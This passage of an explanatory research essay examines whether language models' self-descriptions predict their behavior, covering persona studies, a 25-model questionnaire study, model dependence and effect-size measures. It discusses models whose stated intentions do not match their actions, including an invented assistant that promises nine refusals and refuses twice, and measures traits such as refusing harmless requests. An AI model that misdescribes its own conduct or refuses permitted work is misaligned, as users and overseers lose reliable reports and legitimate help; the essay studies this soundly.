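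The correlation also depends on how many times each persona is run. The earlier formula for splitting a correlation applies with personas in place of people, and the within-persona term is zero if the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes earlier research in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variance in models' survey answers but had little effect on how models labeled texts. If the persona explains 60% of the variance in the questionnaire and 10% in the task, and the personas' usual scores correlate at .6, running each persona once will give a correlation of √.6 × √.1 × .6, or about .15. Averaging many runs of each persona would bring the correlation close to .6, and neither value is the obvious one to compare with Kraus's .38.

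### What happens when the persona text changes

If a correlation comes from the persona text, it should weaken when the text reveals less. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports this pattern for user simulators, which play the part of a chatbot's users. Personas' self-reports agreed closely with their behavior, with average correlations of .74 to .92, but the agreement fell steadily as the descriptions became less explicit. These correlations are calculated for each persona separately, so normative agreement could account for a good part of them.

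Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, varied the persona text more systematically. They turned 15 studies of people into a benchmark of 30 tests and ran it on 12 models. Four tests compare simulated questionnaire answers with human ones. Eleven check whether a change in the situation, such as a more casual website, shifts choices as it did in people. The other 15 check coherence, meaning whether questionnaire scores relate to each other and to traits such as age and income as they do in people. The models' average benchmark scores were between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

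Those averages make the models look better at simulating behavior than they are, because a simulation scores 50 even if the situation makes no difference. With personas that list only age, sex, education and income, the median behavior score was 51.5. Under the scoring formula, the simulated people showed the behavior only about 1.15 times as often in one situation as in the other.

Li and colleagues compared these bare personas with three richer kinds: an invented biography, a biography that includes general views on privacy, and a biography written for the particular test. The last kind can nearly give away the answer, as with a character who "accepts app permissions quickly when the app seems useful".

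The wording of the personas could greatly change the results. One test measured whether people give more honest information when a website links to its privacy policy. Personas with general privacy views gave fake information almost every time, with or without the link. Personas written for the test gave fake information 100 times out of 100 without the link and 21 times with it. On a questionnaire item about shredding or burning personal documents, 461 of 759 personas with general privacy views chose the highest answer, compared with 754 of 759 personas written for the questionnaire. Only one persona in the second group mentioned not having the equipment.

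Both the statements and the choices therefore depend heavily on the text. The coherence scores hardly do. Their averages for the four kinds of persona lie between 58.6 and 59.9, and even the bare personas, whose descriptions say nothing about privacy, do about as well as the others. So the relations between scales probably come largely from the model's own picture of what goes with what. In one of the best results, a simulated person explains that being very concerned makes her see more risk, which makes her less willing to disclose anything. That is almost a summary of the theory under test. (A low-scoring one admits that it should care about security but finds simple passwords easier, which sounds rather more like a person.)

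None of the 30 tests checks whether the personas with the strongest privacy attitudes also protect their privacy most. The coherence tests relate statements to other statements or to demographics, and the behavior tests compare group averages. A model could score 100 on all three parts even if its personas' attitudes were unrelated to their behavior.

### Do persona effects carry over?

A correlation across personas is more useful if it also holds for the next model and the next wording of the prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this in seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers, A and B, moved:

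effect = log[P(A)/P(B)] with one value of the attribute − log[P(A)/P(B)] with another value

They then used 181 questions to estimate how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, and predicted the effects on 45 new questions. The benchmark used a single multiplier for all attributes. In OLMo-3, the clearest case, separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question beat the benchmark by 3.1 points, where a point is 1% of the total squared effect. Multipliers taken from the other models did 1.8 points worse than the benchmark on average. Of the 42 transfers between models, 40 did worse than the benchmark, 29 of them clearly.

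Rewording the prompt had a similarly harmful effect. The multipliers before and after rewording had a similarity of .97 to .99, but subtracting their common average reduced this to between .15 and .63. As with normative agreement, most of the similarity came from what all the attributes shared.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that researchers need to measure the correlation between self-reports and behavior again for each model and prompt, although the study didn't compare the two. A correlation found with short personas may not hold for long ones. In the models without assistant training, a trait kept only 2 to 10% of its effect when it was one line in a full biography. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) similarly found that as they added detail to the personas, the average distance between the personas' internal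 representations in one model fell from 14.38 to 5.90. Longer life stories may therefore produce a less varied population than a list of ages and genders.

The model's picture of people can also be wrong, so a coherent set of personas can still be a set of stereotypes. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated answers with American surveys, the models got the direction of the difference between two groups right 57 to 70% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

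### When personas are the right population

Sometimes researchers want to study the characters themselves. A company with 200 companion characters might ask whether the ones that describe themselves as more careful with medical advice are more careful. In that case, the persona prompt is part of the product, and its influence on both self-descriptions and behavior is no longer a flaw in the study. The same is true of user simulators, if the question is whether the simulated users behave as they describe themselves.

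The company would have to use its customers' actual character prompts, keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, and run each character many times. It should also choose tasks where the persona text doesn't already dictate the behavior. Even then, the questionnaire may well not predict what the characters do. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made models' self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next, but behavior still didn't follow the self-reports.

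Many companies deploy only one character, such as a customer service agent with a name and a cheerful manner. A correlation across characters could help them choose between candidates, but it wouldn't show whether the chosen agent does what it says it will do. They would need to compare that agent's stated intentions with its behavior.

Researchers could also treat the ordinary assistant as a character that training has taught the model to play. It would then be one more point on the graph, and they could check whether it lies on the line that fits the others. In the invented example, the line predicts nine refusals from a character who promises nine, but the assistant promised nine and refused twice.

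## Treating different models as a population

The closest match to the human design uses a different model for each data point. Developers train their models separately, so researchers can test whether models with higher self-reported levels of a trait also show more of it in their behavior. This between-model correlation has the same form as Kraus's correlations across people, but there are far fewer models than people, and many models are closely related.

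### The study of 25 models

Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may not describe how models differ, so Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. In 240 of the items, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. He gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation.

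The ratings of the 240 statements fell into five groups, which Contreras treats as traits. Responsiveness is adapting to users and engaging with them. Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness covers caution and refusals, boldness covers originality and confidence, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue.

To measure behavior, he sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on all five traits, about 37 ratings per model. Three AI judges rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column shows the correlations from the first column, corrected for unreliable measurement.

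| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges | First column, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | .15 |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings is .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. People's ratings have reliabilities of only .31 to .62, so even perfect self-reports would correlate with them at .55 to .78, depending on the trait. But noisy ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. It has the most reliable ratings of the five, and people and AI judges largely agree about which models are guarded, yet the models' own descriptions don't match. Llama 4 Maverick described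 itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. (In an earlier version of the paper, guardedness had a positive correlation. It disappeared when Contreras corrected a mistake in how he scored items that run in opposite directions.)

Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of .40. That is 71% of the highest value the noisy ratings allow, although the interval runs from −.18 to .70. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with word count, so it may reflect how much unrequested material people notice rather than length.

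For responsiveness, self-reports agree much better with AI judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18). The difference is barely significant, and wouldn't be after correcting for the five traits tested. If the difference is real, the self-reports and the AI judges' ratings may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A researcher who used only AI judges would then conclude that models' self-reports match their behavior, even though people's ratings of the same answers would show little connection.

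Which models claim more of a trait in their self-reports depends on how Contreras asked. A model's scores on the statements barely changed between one half of the runs and the other, with correlations of at least .965 across models. He wrote the situation items to measure the same tendencies as the statements, but the two sets of items ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). All the correlations in the table use the statements, and the situation items might have given different ones.

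### How precise 25 models can be

With so few models, a single correlation is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its interval is to transform r into a quantity whose error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

If a study of 25 independent models found Kraus's average correlation of .38, z would be .400, with a standard error of 1/√22, or .213. The 95% interval for z would run from −.018 to .818, which converts back to a correlation between about −.02 and .67. That range includes both no relation at all and a relation stronger than almost any in attitude research. The study would need around 280 independent models to narrow the interval to about .10 on either side. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 50 models.

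Averaging the correlations for the five traits narrows the interval because their errors partly cancel. A single correlation of .09 across 25 models would have an interval from −.32 to .47. An average of five would have an interval from about −.10 to .27 if their errors were independent.

Contreras's interval of −.07 to .18 is narrower still. He calculated it with a bootstrap, recalculating the average for 10,000 samples of 25 models, each drawn at random from the original 25 with repeats allowed. The interval may be narrower because some of the self-reported traits are negatively related, so their errors cancel more than independent errors would. But this kind of bootstrap can also give intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so the upper limit of .27 is safer to use.

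Both intervals are for the average of the five correlations. They are good evidence that self-reports don't predict behavior well on average across the five traits, but one trait could easily be an exception, as verbosity may be.

### Whether models differ enough to be individuals

A correlation across models makes sense only if the models differ in lasting ways. They do differ in how they write. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the patterns it used survived when another model rewrote or translated the texts. But a model may have a recognizable style without having distinctive attitudes.

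Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to separate a model's particular judgments from its general habits. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Their analysis adds noise to the sum that split a model's behavior into shared and specific parts:

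yₘᵢₖ = μ + aₘ + sᵢ + dₘᵢ + eₘᵢₖ

Here yₘᵢₖ is model m's rating of word i on attempt k. The new term, eₘᵢₖ, is the variation between repeated ratings. The other terms are as before, with words in place of situations, so aₘ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low and dₘᵢ is specific to this model and word.

For example, suppose models on average rate "wrestling" 5.5 for masculinity, and one model's ratings across all words average 0.3 higher than the other models' ratings. Its expected rating for "wrestling" is 5.8. If its average rating for the word is actually 6.5, the remaining 0.7 is specific to how that model rates "wrestling".

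Such word-specific differences made up an average of 16.9% of the variance across the 14 scales, and the shared part 32.1%. The rest was general rating tendencies and noise. The word-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. Kriegmair and Wulff also ran the analysis on simulated data with no word-specific differences. It never attributed more than about 0.03% of the variance to such differences, so the 16.9% isn't an artifact of the method.

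A model's deviations on 13 scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did. This comparison averages over all the other models, so it doesn't show whether the two models from OpenAI or the two from Alibaba resembled each other more than they resembled the other models.

This is good evidence that models have stable individual differences, but it doesn't address behavior. A model that considers "gambling" unusually relevant to morality might discourage a user from betting, or it might help without comment. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context and whether they predict what models do. The study also has only ten models, despite its millions of ratings.

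The 16.9% also isn't the most relevant share for a study like Contreras's. Kriegmair and Wulff treat aₘ as bias, because a model that rates everything highly may just tend to pick high numbers. But on a questionnaire about caution, a model that gives cautious answers to every item has a high level of the trait. Researchers try to distinguish the bias from the trait by wording items in opposite directions.

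Models also keep roughly the same order when the situation changes. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 dilemmas about cultural values, such as obedience versus personal freedom, in which both options were defensible. The models chose the freer or more secular option 57% of the time when acting as a user's agent and 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behavior. Their rank orders still agreed across roles more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved a lot, and one, T-lite, went from 19th place to 4th. A questionnaire may therefore be reliable for identifying the extreme models but little use for ranking the rest.

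### Models with common ancestors

Didenko and colleagues' sample of 20 models effectively contained 19, because Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 dilemmas that both could answer. Most related models aren't identical, but counting them separately still causes some double counting, because developers typically reuse data and methods from one model to the next and may build a new model directly on an old one.

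Suppose two developers have four models each. For each model, researchers count how many of ten risky requests it says it would refuse and how many it actually refuses.

| Developer | Model | Says | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| North | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| North | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| North | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| South | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| South | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| South | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| South | 4 | 2 | 2 |

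Among models from the same developer, stated and actual refusals are unrelated. Across all eight models they correlate at .80, and the usual test gives a p-value of about .02. But the whole correlation comes from North's models having more stated and more actual refusals than South's. With two developers, there was a 50% chance that the one with more stated refusals would also have more actual refusals, even if the two measures were unrelated.

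Models from the same developer resemble each other, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models from a public leaderboard, this rate was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture, with other features held constant. In a set of 71 models, the company effect was only 2 points. Some pairs are much closer. Two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a language model from the same line, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

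Models from different developers can also have a common source, because developers may train a model on another model's outputs (distillation) or on synthetic text collected from the web. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that shared data and synthetic text may explain why models from different companies write such similar answers to open-ended requests. In their study, the average similarity between two models' answers was .71 to .82, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between .1 and .2.

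Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will inevitably be similar. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with clearly different ideas still had a similarity above .8. The original study's pairs exceeded .8 two or three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for this, but without human answers for comparison we can't tell how unusual it is.

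Convergence and dependence are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. If every model compares time to a river, the models don't differ on this point, so a correlation across them suffers from range restriction. Dependence means that some models deviate from the average in the same direction, as North's and South's do. A study of how alike models are in general can't measure dependence, because general similarity includes everything all models share.

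The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlate at .74 to .82 across 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

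Linguists have a similar problem, since related languages share features inherited from a common ancestor. A simple remedy is to give each language family its own average. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this removes only part of the dependence because it ignores the branches inside a family. Some linguists therefore use a full family tree. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) adds that such trees leave out contact between languages, such as word borrowing. Distillation would be the equivalent of contact for models. A tree of models would be harder to draw because many developers don't disclose what they trained on.

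Adjusting for developer also leaves few groups to compare. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the standard corrections for clustered data need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. In Contreras's analysis of individual ratings, self-reported verbosity was significantly related to people's ratings under one such correction, with the 25 models as clusters (p = .011), but not under two more conservative methods.

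The design effect gives an estimate of how much family ties could change his main result. Twelve of the 25 models have at least one sibling: four are from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two from DeepSeek. For a correlation, siblings add less information only to the extent that they are alike in both self-report and behavior. In the worst case, siblings would be identical in both, and the 25 models would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The upper limit for the average correlation would then rise from .27 to about .36, which is still just below .38. Similarity between models from different developers could raise the limit further.

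Contreras also recalculated the results 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The correlation for verbosity ranged from .20 to .47, so no single developer accounted for it.

### Four candidate populations

Standard statistical methods assume that the units in a study are exchangeable and independent. Units are exchangeable if swapping their names wouldn't change what we expect of them. Two strangers picked from a crowd are exchangeable, but a parent and a child are not. Models could form a population in at least four ways, and only some of these meet both conditions.

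| Population | What researchers sample | Exchangeable | Independent | Where a result applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Products available at one time | No, because size, date and purpose differ | Partly | Products of that period |
| Versions and sizes in one family | One developer's product line | No, because they have an order | No | That product line |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | Further training from the same starting point | Yes, if researchers assign the training at random | Yes, given the base model | That base model with similar training |
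| Retrainings with new random seeds | Chance events in one training recipe | Yes | Yes, given the recipe | That recipe |

Released models are the most useful to study because people use them. They also vary more than the others, and measuring a correlation requires variation. But they are not a random sample of any population. Contreras picked his to cover different countries, sizes and designs, and replaced three that he had trouble accessing, so his sample is varied but not representative.

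Public leaderboards offer larger samples of models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) treats the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard as test-takers, because psychometric methods need many respondents. But the number of entries can be misleading, since many may be modified copies of a few popular models.

Versions and sizes within one model family are the least like a sample of people. If a developer makes each version a little more honest and also teaches it to describe itself as more honest, self-described and actual honesty will correlate across versions. So would any other two quantities that rose over the same period, even unrelated ones. A model family is better suited to other questions, such as whether the gap between how models describe their behavior and how they behave shrinks as they get larger.

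Researchers could make 100 copies of one open model and fine-tune each, meaning train it further, on a small random selection of conversations. The copies would be identical before this training, so any differences afterwards would come from the conversations or from chance. If copies that came to describe themselves as more cautious also refused more, this would show that the same training affects both. But some conversations might include both refusals and statements about being careful, and then the correlation would largely reflect how the researchers put the data together, much as it can reflect the persona text in a study of characters. Fine-tuned models that strangers have uploaded differ from these copies because many start from one another and their makers chose the data for their own purposes.

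Retraining a model with a new random seed changes only the random parts of training, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the data. This is the cleanest of the four designs. The copies are independent given a fixed training procedure, and researchers could in principle make as many as they like. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether models trained under controlled conditions differ at all. A program guesses which model wrote a text, and accuracy above chance means the models have recognizable features.

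Even so, retrained copies would probably differ much less than people do, so a weak correlation between what they say and what they do could result from range restriction. A strong correlation would show that chance differences in training affect both together, but it wouldn't show that products from different companies act more cautiously when they sound more cautious. Training a large model from scratch is also far too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers would have to use small models or repeat only the last stages of training.

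### Describing current models and predicting new ones

Whether released models count as a population depends on what a researcher wants to say about them. For someone choosing among the 25 models in Contreras's study, the study is a census, because those models don't need to represent any others. It also doesn't matter that some of them are related, such as the four from OpenAI, because the person choosing wants to know about each one. The remaining uncertainty comes from the measurements, for instance from having only 20 requests and about 37 human ratings per model. The correlation of .09 then describes these 25 models, and means that their self-descriptions are a poor guide to choosing among them.

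Contreras's interval allows for other models, which means treating the 25 as a sample from a larger population. One defense is that studies of people rarely use random samples either. They recruit students or online volunteers, who also share languages, schools and news sources. But about half of Contreras's models are closely related to another model in the set, whereas hardly anyone in a study of 500 volunteers has a brother or sister in it. The set of models is also easier to change, since a company could release ten slightly different fine-tunes next week and shift the average without making anything new. The average also gives a model with millions of users the same weight as one that almost nobody uses.

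It seems reasonable to treat released models as a population when describing the current market, as long as the researchers say which models they counted. The case for doing so to predict future models is much weaker. Developers decide what their models are like, and could respond to a study like this one by training models to describe themselves more accurately. Models may also become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, and if the same is true of attitudes, range restriction will weaken future correlations more than current ones.

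The best test would be to use Contreras's results to predict how verbose people will find models released since he collected his data in March and April 2026, and then ask people. Anyone could do this by giving the models the 100-item version of his questionnaire, which he has published with the scoring code and all the data. Models from developers outside the original 17 would make the strongest test, because a new GPT would mostly show whether OpenAI has kept its habits.

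## Which human effect sizes keep a meaning for a model

Human studies of attitudes and behavior report correlations, the effects of experiments, and the share of people who did what they said they would. For some of these results, the nearest equivalent is a study of many models, while for others a single model is enough, and a few have no comparable number.

### The argument for dropping human tests

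Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI and develop new tests for it instead. They compare a language model that takes a personality test to a robot arm wearing a heart rate monitor. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died.

Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists fit a measurement model to the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults:

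Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer to item i, ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's intercept, λᵢ is the loading (how strongly the answer depends on the trait), and εᵢ is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if people with the same trait level answer in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and it can fail even between two groups of people, for example if a word means different things in two cultures.

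Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times. In people, the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things has a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4 the loading was .25, so the trait explains only about 6%. The researchers had to drop another 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

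The 100 repetitions are runs of one model, like the 401 responses per model that Peereboom and colleagues collected, so they can't show whether GPT-4 has the five traits. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable, but their main point doesn't depend on doing so. Anyone who interprets a model's score as a measure of a human trait needs evidence that the test works the same way in models as in people.

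Average scores can make a model look human even when it ignores what the questionnaire items are about. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that picks the same option for every item can also average near 3, because questionnaires include items worded in opposite directions and reverse the scores of some of them.

Contreras's questionnaire is the kind of test they ask for, since he wrote it about things chatbots do. But the better a test fits models, the fewer human results there are to compare with. For example, an item about adding unrequested disclaimers makes little sense for most people, so there is no human spread or correlation to compare with the model's.

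However, the argument concerns scores that stand for a hidden trait, and some measures don't involve one. If a model says it would refuse to look up a stranger's address and then looks it up, its words and actions don't match, regardless of how any test item loads on a trait. Researchers only need to check that the model understood the question and that the question described the same act. Sühr and colleagues also allow the use of human concepts where there is substantial evidence that they apply to models. Researchers therefore have to judge separately for each measure whether a comparison holds.

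### Correlations

Kraus's mean of .38 comes from comparing people with one another, so only a study that compares models with one another produces the same kind of figure. Contreras's average of .09 comes from such a study, unlike the figures for runs, situations and personas.

Even for a between-model correlation, .38 may be the wrong human figure. It concerns attitudes, while many studies of models ask what the model would do, which is closer to an intention. Intentions predict people's behavior better. Sheeran's 2002 review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants found that intentions explained 28% of the variance in behavior, a correlation of .53, as reported in *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015). Contreras's statements describe habits, so neither .38 nor .53 is an obvious benchmark for them.

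The size of a correlation also depends on how widely attitudes vary. If the standard deviation of attitudes were half as large among models as among people, range restriction alone would shrink a correlation of .38 to .20, and a researcher who compared the two correlations would wrongly conclude that attitudes matter less in models.

Differences in reliability can distort the comparison in either direction. Averaging many runs makes a model's self-report steadier than one person's single answer, while noisy ratings of the model's behavior weaken the correlation. A researcher should compare model and human correlations that are either both corrected for unreliability or both uncorrected.

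The sign of a correlation is easier to compare between people and models than its size, because differences in spread and random error change how strong the correlation looks without reversing it. If people who call themselves cautious take fewer risks, we can reasonably ask whether models that call themselves cautious do too. But with 25 models, the sign is often unclear.

A correlation across one person's options, as in the study of contraception, can also be computed for one model that rates several options and chooses among them. Its size depends on which options the researchers include. Adding an option that everybody dislikes and nobody chooses will usually raise the correlation, so the human and model studies would have to use the same list for their correlations to be comparable.

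### Experiments and the choice of standard deviation

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, point out that a correlation doesn't show how much behavior will change if somebody changes people's intentions. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group. In every experiment, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, it changed intentions by d = .66 and behavior by d = .36, relative to the control group.

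The effect size d is the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation within the groups

On average, treated people's intentions were about two thirds of a standard deviation stronger than those of controls, and treated people scored about one third of a standard deviation higher on behavior.

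With a correlation of .53, a linear model predicts that a person whose intention is .66 standard deviations stronger will score .53 × .66, or .35, standard deviations higher on behavior. The experiments found .36. Any correlation below 1 predicts a smaller change in behavior than in intention, so it doesn't follow from these figures that intentions control behavior less than the correlational studies had suggested, as Prestwich and colleagues conclude. The prediction may be this close partly by luck, since a treatment can also change behavior in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

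Effect sizes that use the standard deviation are difficult to apply to a model. The standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another in a human experiment, but in an experiment on one model it reflects how much repeated runs differ, which can be very little.

Suppose a persuasive message raises the average attitude by half a point on a five-point scale, both in a group of people and in a model. If people's attitudes have a standard deviation of 1, Cohen's d is .5/1 = .5. If the model's attitude has a standard deviation of .1 across runs, d is .5/.1 = 5. The model's d is ten times as large even though the message moved both averages by the same amount.

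Researchers can also change the model's d without changing the effect. If they treat the average of 25 runs as one data point, the standard deviation falls to .02 and d rises to 25. A higher temperature usually makes the answers vary more, which lowers d. For items that always get the same answer, such as the 18 that Sühr and colleagues left out, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness in *The Personality Illusion* has a similar problem.

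Comparing the d for attitudes with the d for behavior doesn't solve this. In the same example, each person and each run might then face one yes-or-no choice, and the message might raise the share who say yes from 45% to 55% among both people and runs. When that share is near 50%, the standard deviation of the choice is about 50 percentage points.

| | Shift | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
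| People's attitude | 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 |
| People's behavior | 10 percentage points | 50 | 0.2 |
| Model's attitude | 0.5 points | 0.1 | 5 |
| Model's behavior | 10 percentage points | 50 | 0.2 |

The raw shifts are identical in people and in the model, but the behavior effect is 40% of the attitude effect in people and 4% of it in the model. Anyone who saw only the last column would wrongly think that the model had changed its words but hardly its behavior, while people had mostly followed through.

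A better measure for this purpose is the change in behavior per unit of attitude change, in raw units:

b = change in average behavior / change in average attitude

Here b is 10/.5, or 20 percentage points per scale point, for both the people and the model. Because b uses only averages, it doesn't matter whether the scores vary across people or across runs. More runs make the estimate more precise but not larger.

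This measure has limits. It requires the same attitude items and the same behavior in both studies. One point is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale but a sixth on a seven-point scale. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 100 puts them in the same units but can't guarantee that "agree strongly" means as much in one group as in the other, which is the problem of invariance again. Starting points also matter, because a model that already refuses 98% of requests has almost no room to refuse more. If the attitude barely moves, b is very unstable because its denominator is close to zero. Finally, b describes the effect of attitudes only if the message changes behavior by changing attitudes.

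Researchers also cannot recover b from Webb and Sheeran's averages, because the original experiments used different scales and behaviors. They would have to pick one human experiment that reports its raw averages and repeat it with a model. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, covers 193 experimental tests of the effects of changing attitudes, social norms or people's confidence that they can do something. But few health behaviors have an obvious equivalent in a chatbot, so experiments on donating, advising or sharing information would be better candidates.

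If researchers gave the same message to many models and treated each model as one participant, they could calculate d the same way they do for people. But d would still depend on how much those models differ from one another, so the direction of the effect would be safer to compare than its size.

### Who acts on an intention

Sheeran's 2002 review also divided people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, applied the same division to ten studies of exercise with 3,899 participants. The table uses Sheeran's names for the groups and Rhodes and de Bruijn's percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

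| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | Inclined actors, 42% | Inclined abstainers, 36% |
| Did not intend to act | Disinclined actors, 2% | Disinclined abstainers, 21% |

The share of inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but don't, depends on whether it is calculated over all participants or only those who intended to act. They are 36% of all participants but 46% of those who intended to exercise (36 out of 78). In Sheeran's review, which covered exercise, condom use and cancer screening, the median share of intenders who didn't act was 47%. Of those who didn't intend to act, 7% did. Ajzen and colleagues report that the share of intenders who didn't act ranged from 26% to 57%, so there is no single human rate for a model to match.

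Researchers can calculate the same shares for one model. They ask it whether it would refuse each of many requests, then make the requests and check whether it does. If 62% of people's statements match their actions, then 62% is also the average of those people's individual chances of a match, so researchers can fairly compare it with the share of the model's statements that match its actions.

A high match rate can still be misleading if the model nearly always does the same thing. Take an invented model and 100 requests:

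| | Refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Said it would refuse | 81 | 9 |
| Said it would comply | 9 | 1 |

The model carried out 90% of its intended refusals (81 of 90), compared with a median of 53% for people's intentions in Sheeran's review. But it also refused 90% of the requests it had said it would accept (9 of 10), so its statements don't help predict which requests it will refuse. The difference in how often intenders and non-intenders acted was 46 percentage points for people (53% − 7%), while the equivalent difference for this model is zero.

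Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for the overall match rate:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected if statements and actions were unrelated but each kept its overall rate. The model's statements and actions match for 82 requests out of 100. It says it would refuse 90% and refuses 90%, so the expected share is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1, which is also .82, and κ is zero. In the exercise studies, about 62% of people's intentions matched their behavior, compared with 46% expected by chance, so κ is about .30. (Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0, the same four groups give a correlation of about .38, which happens to be Kraus's average.)

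The corrected figures have the same problem as correlations, because they reflect different kinds of variation in people and in the model. People who always exercise usually intend to, and people who never do usually don't, so part of the human κ reflects stable differences between people, whereas the model's κ reflects differences between requests. It is therefore safer to compare only whether each κ is above zero. Kappa is also undefined when both columns are constant, as they were for GPT-5.5 on PropensityBench, and that perfect match should not be counted as a failure. Researchers need the raw rate to judge whether a model does what it says it will, and the corrected rate to judge whether its statements add information beyond its usual behavior.

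The raw rates are comparable only for similar acts, and even then people and models can fail for different reasons. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues describe, 70% of the women who had intended to examine their breasts and hadn't done so said they forgot. In another, 45% of the people who failed to exercise as planned said they were too busy. A model that answers a request in a new conversation has had no week of other commitments since it stated its intention. If it fails to act on 47% of its stated intentions, its failure rate matches the human figure, but these common human reasons don't explain it.

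The match rate also requires a yes-or-no statement. Suppose a model predicts that it will give in to a user in 30 of 100 situations, and it gives in 30 times. If researchers record that prediction as a "no" because it is below half, they will count 30 mismatches even though the prediction was exactly right. The average gap between the predicted and actual rates is the better measure in such cases.

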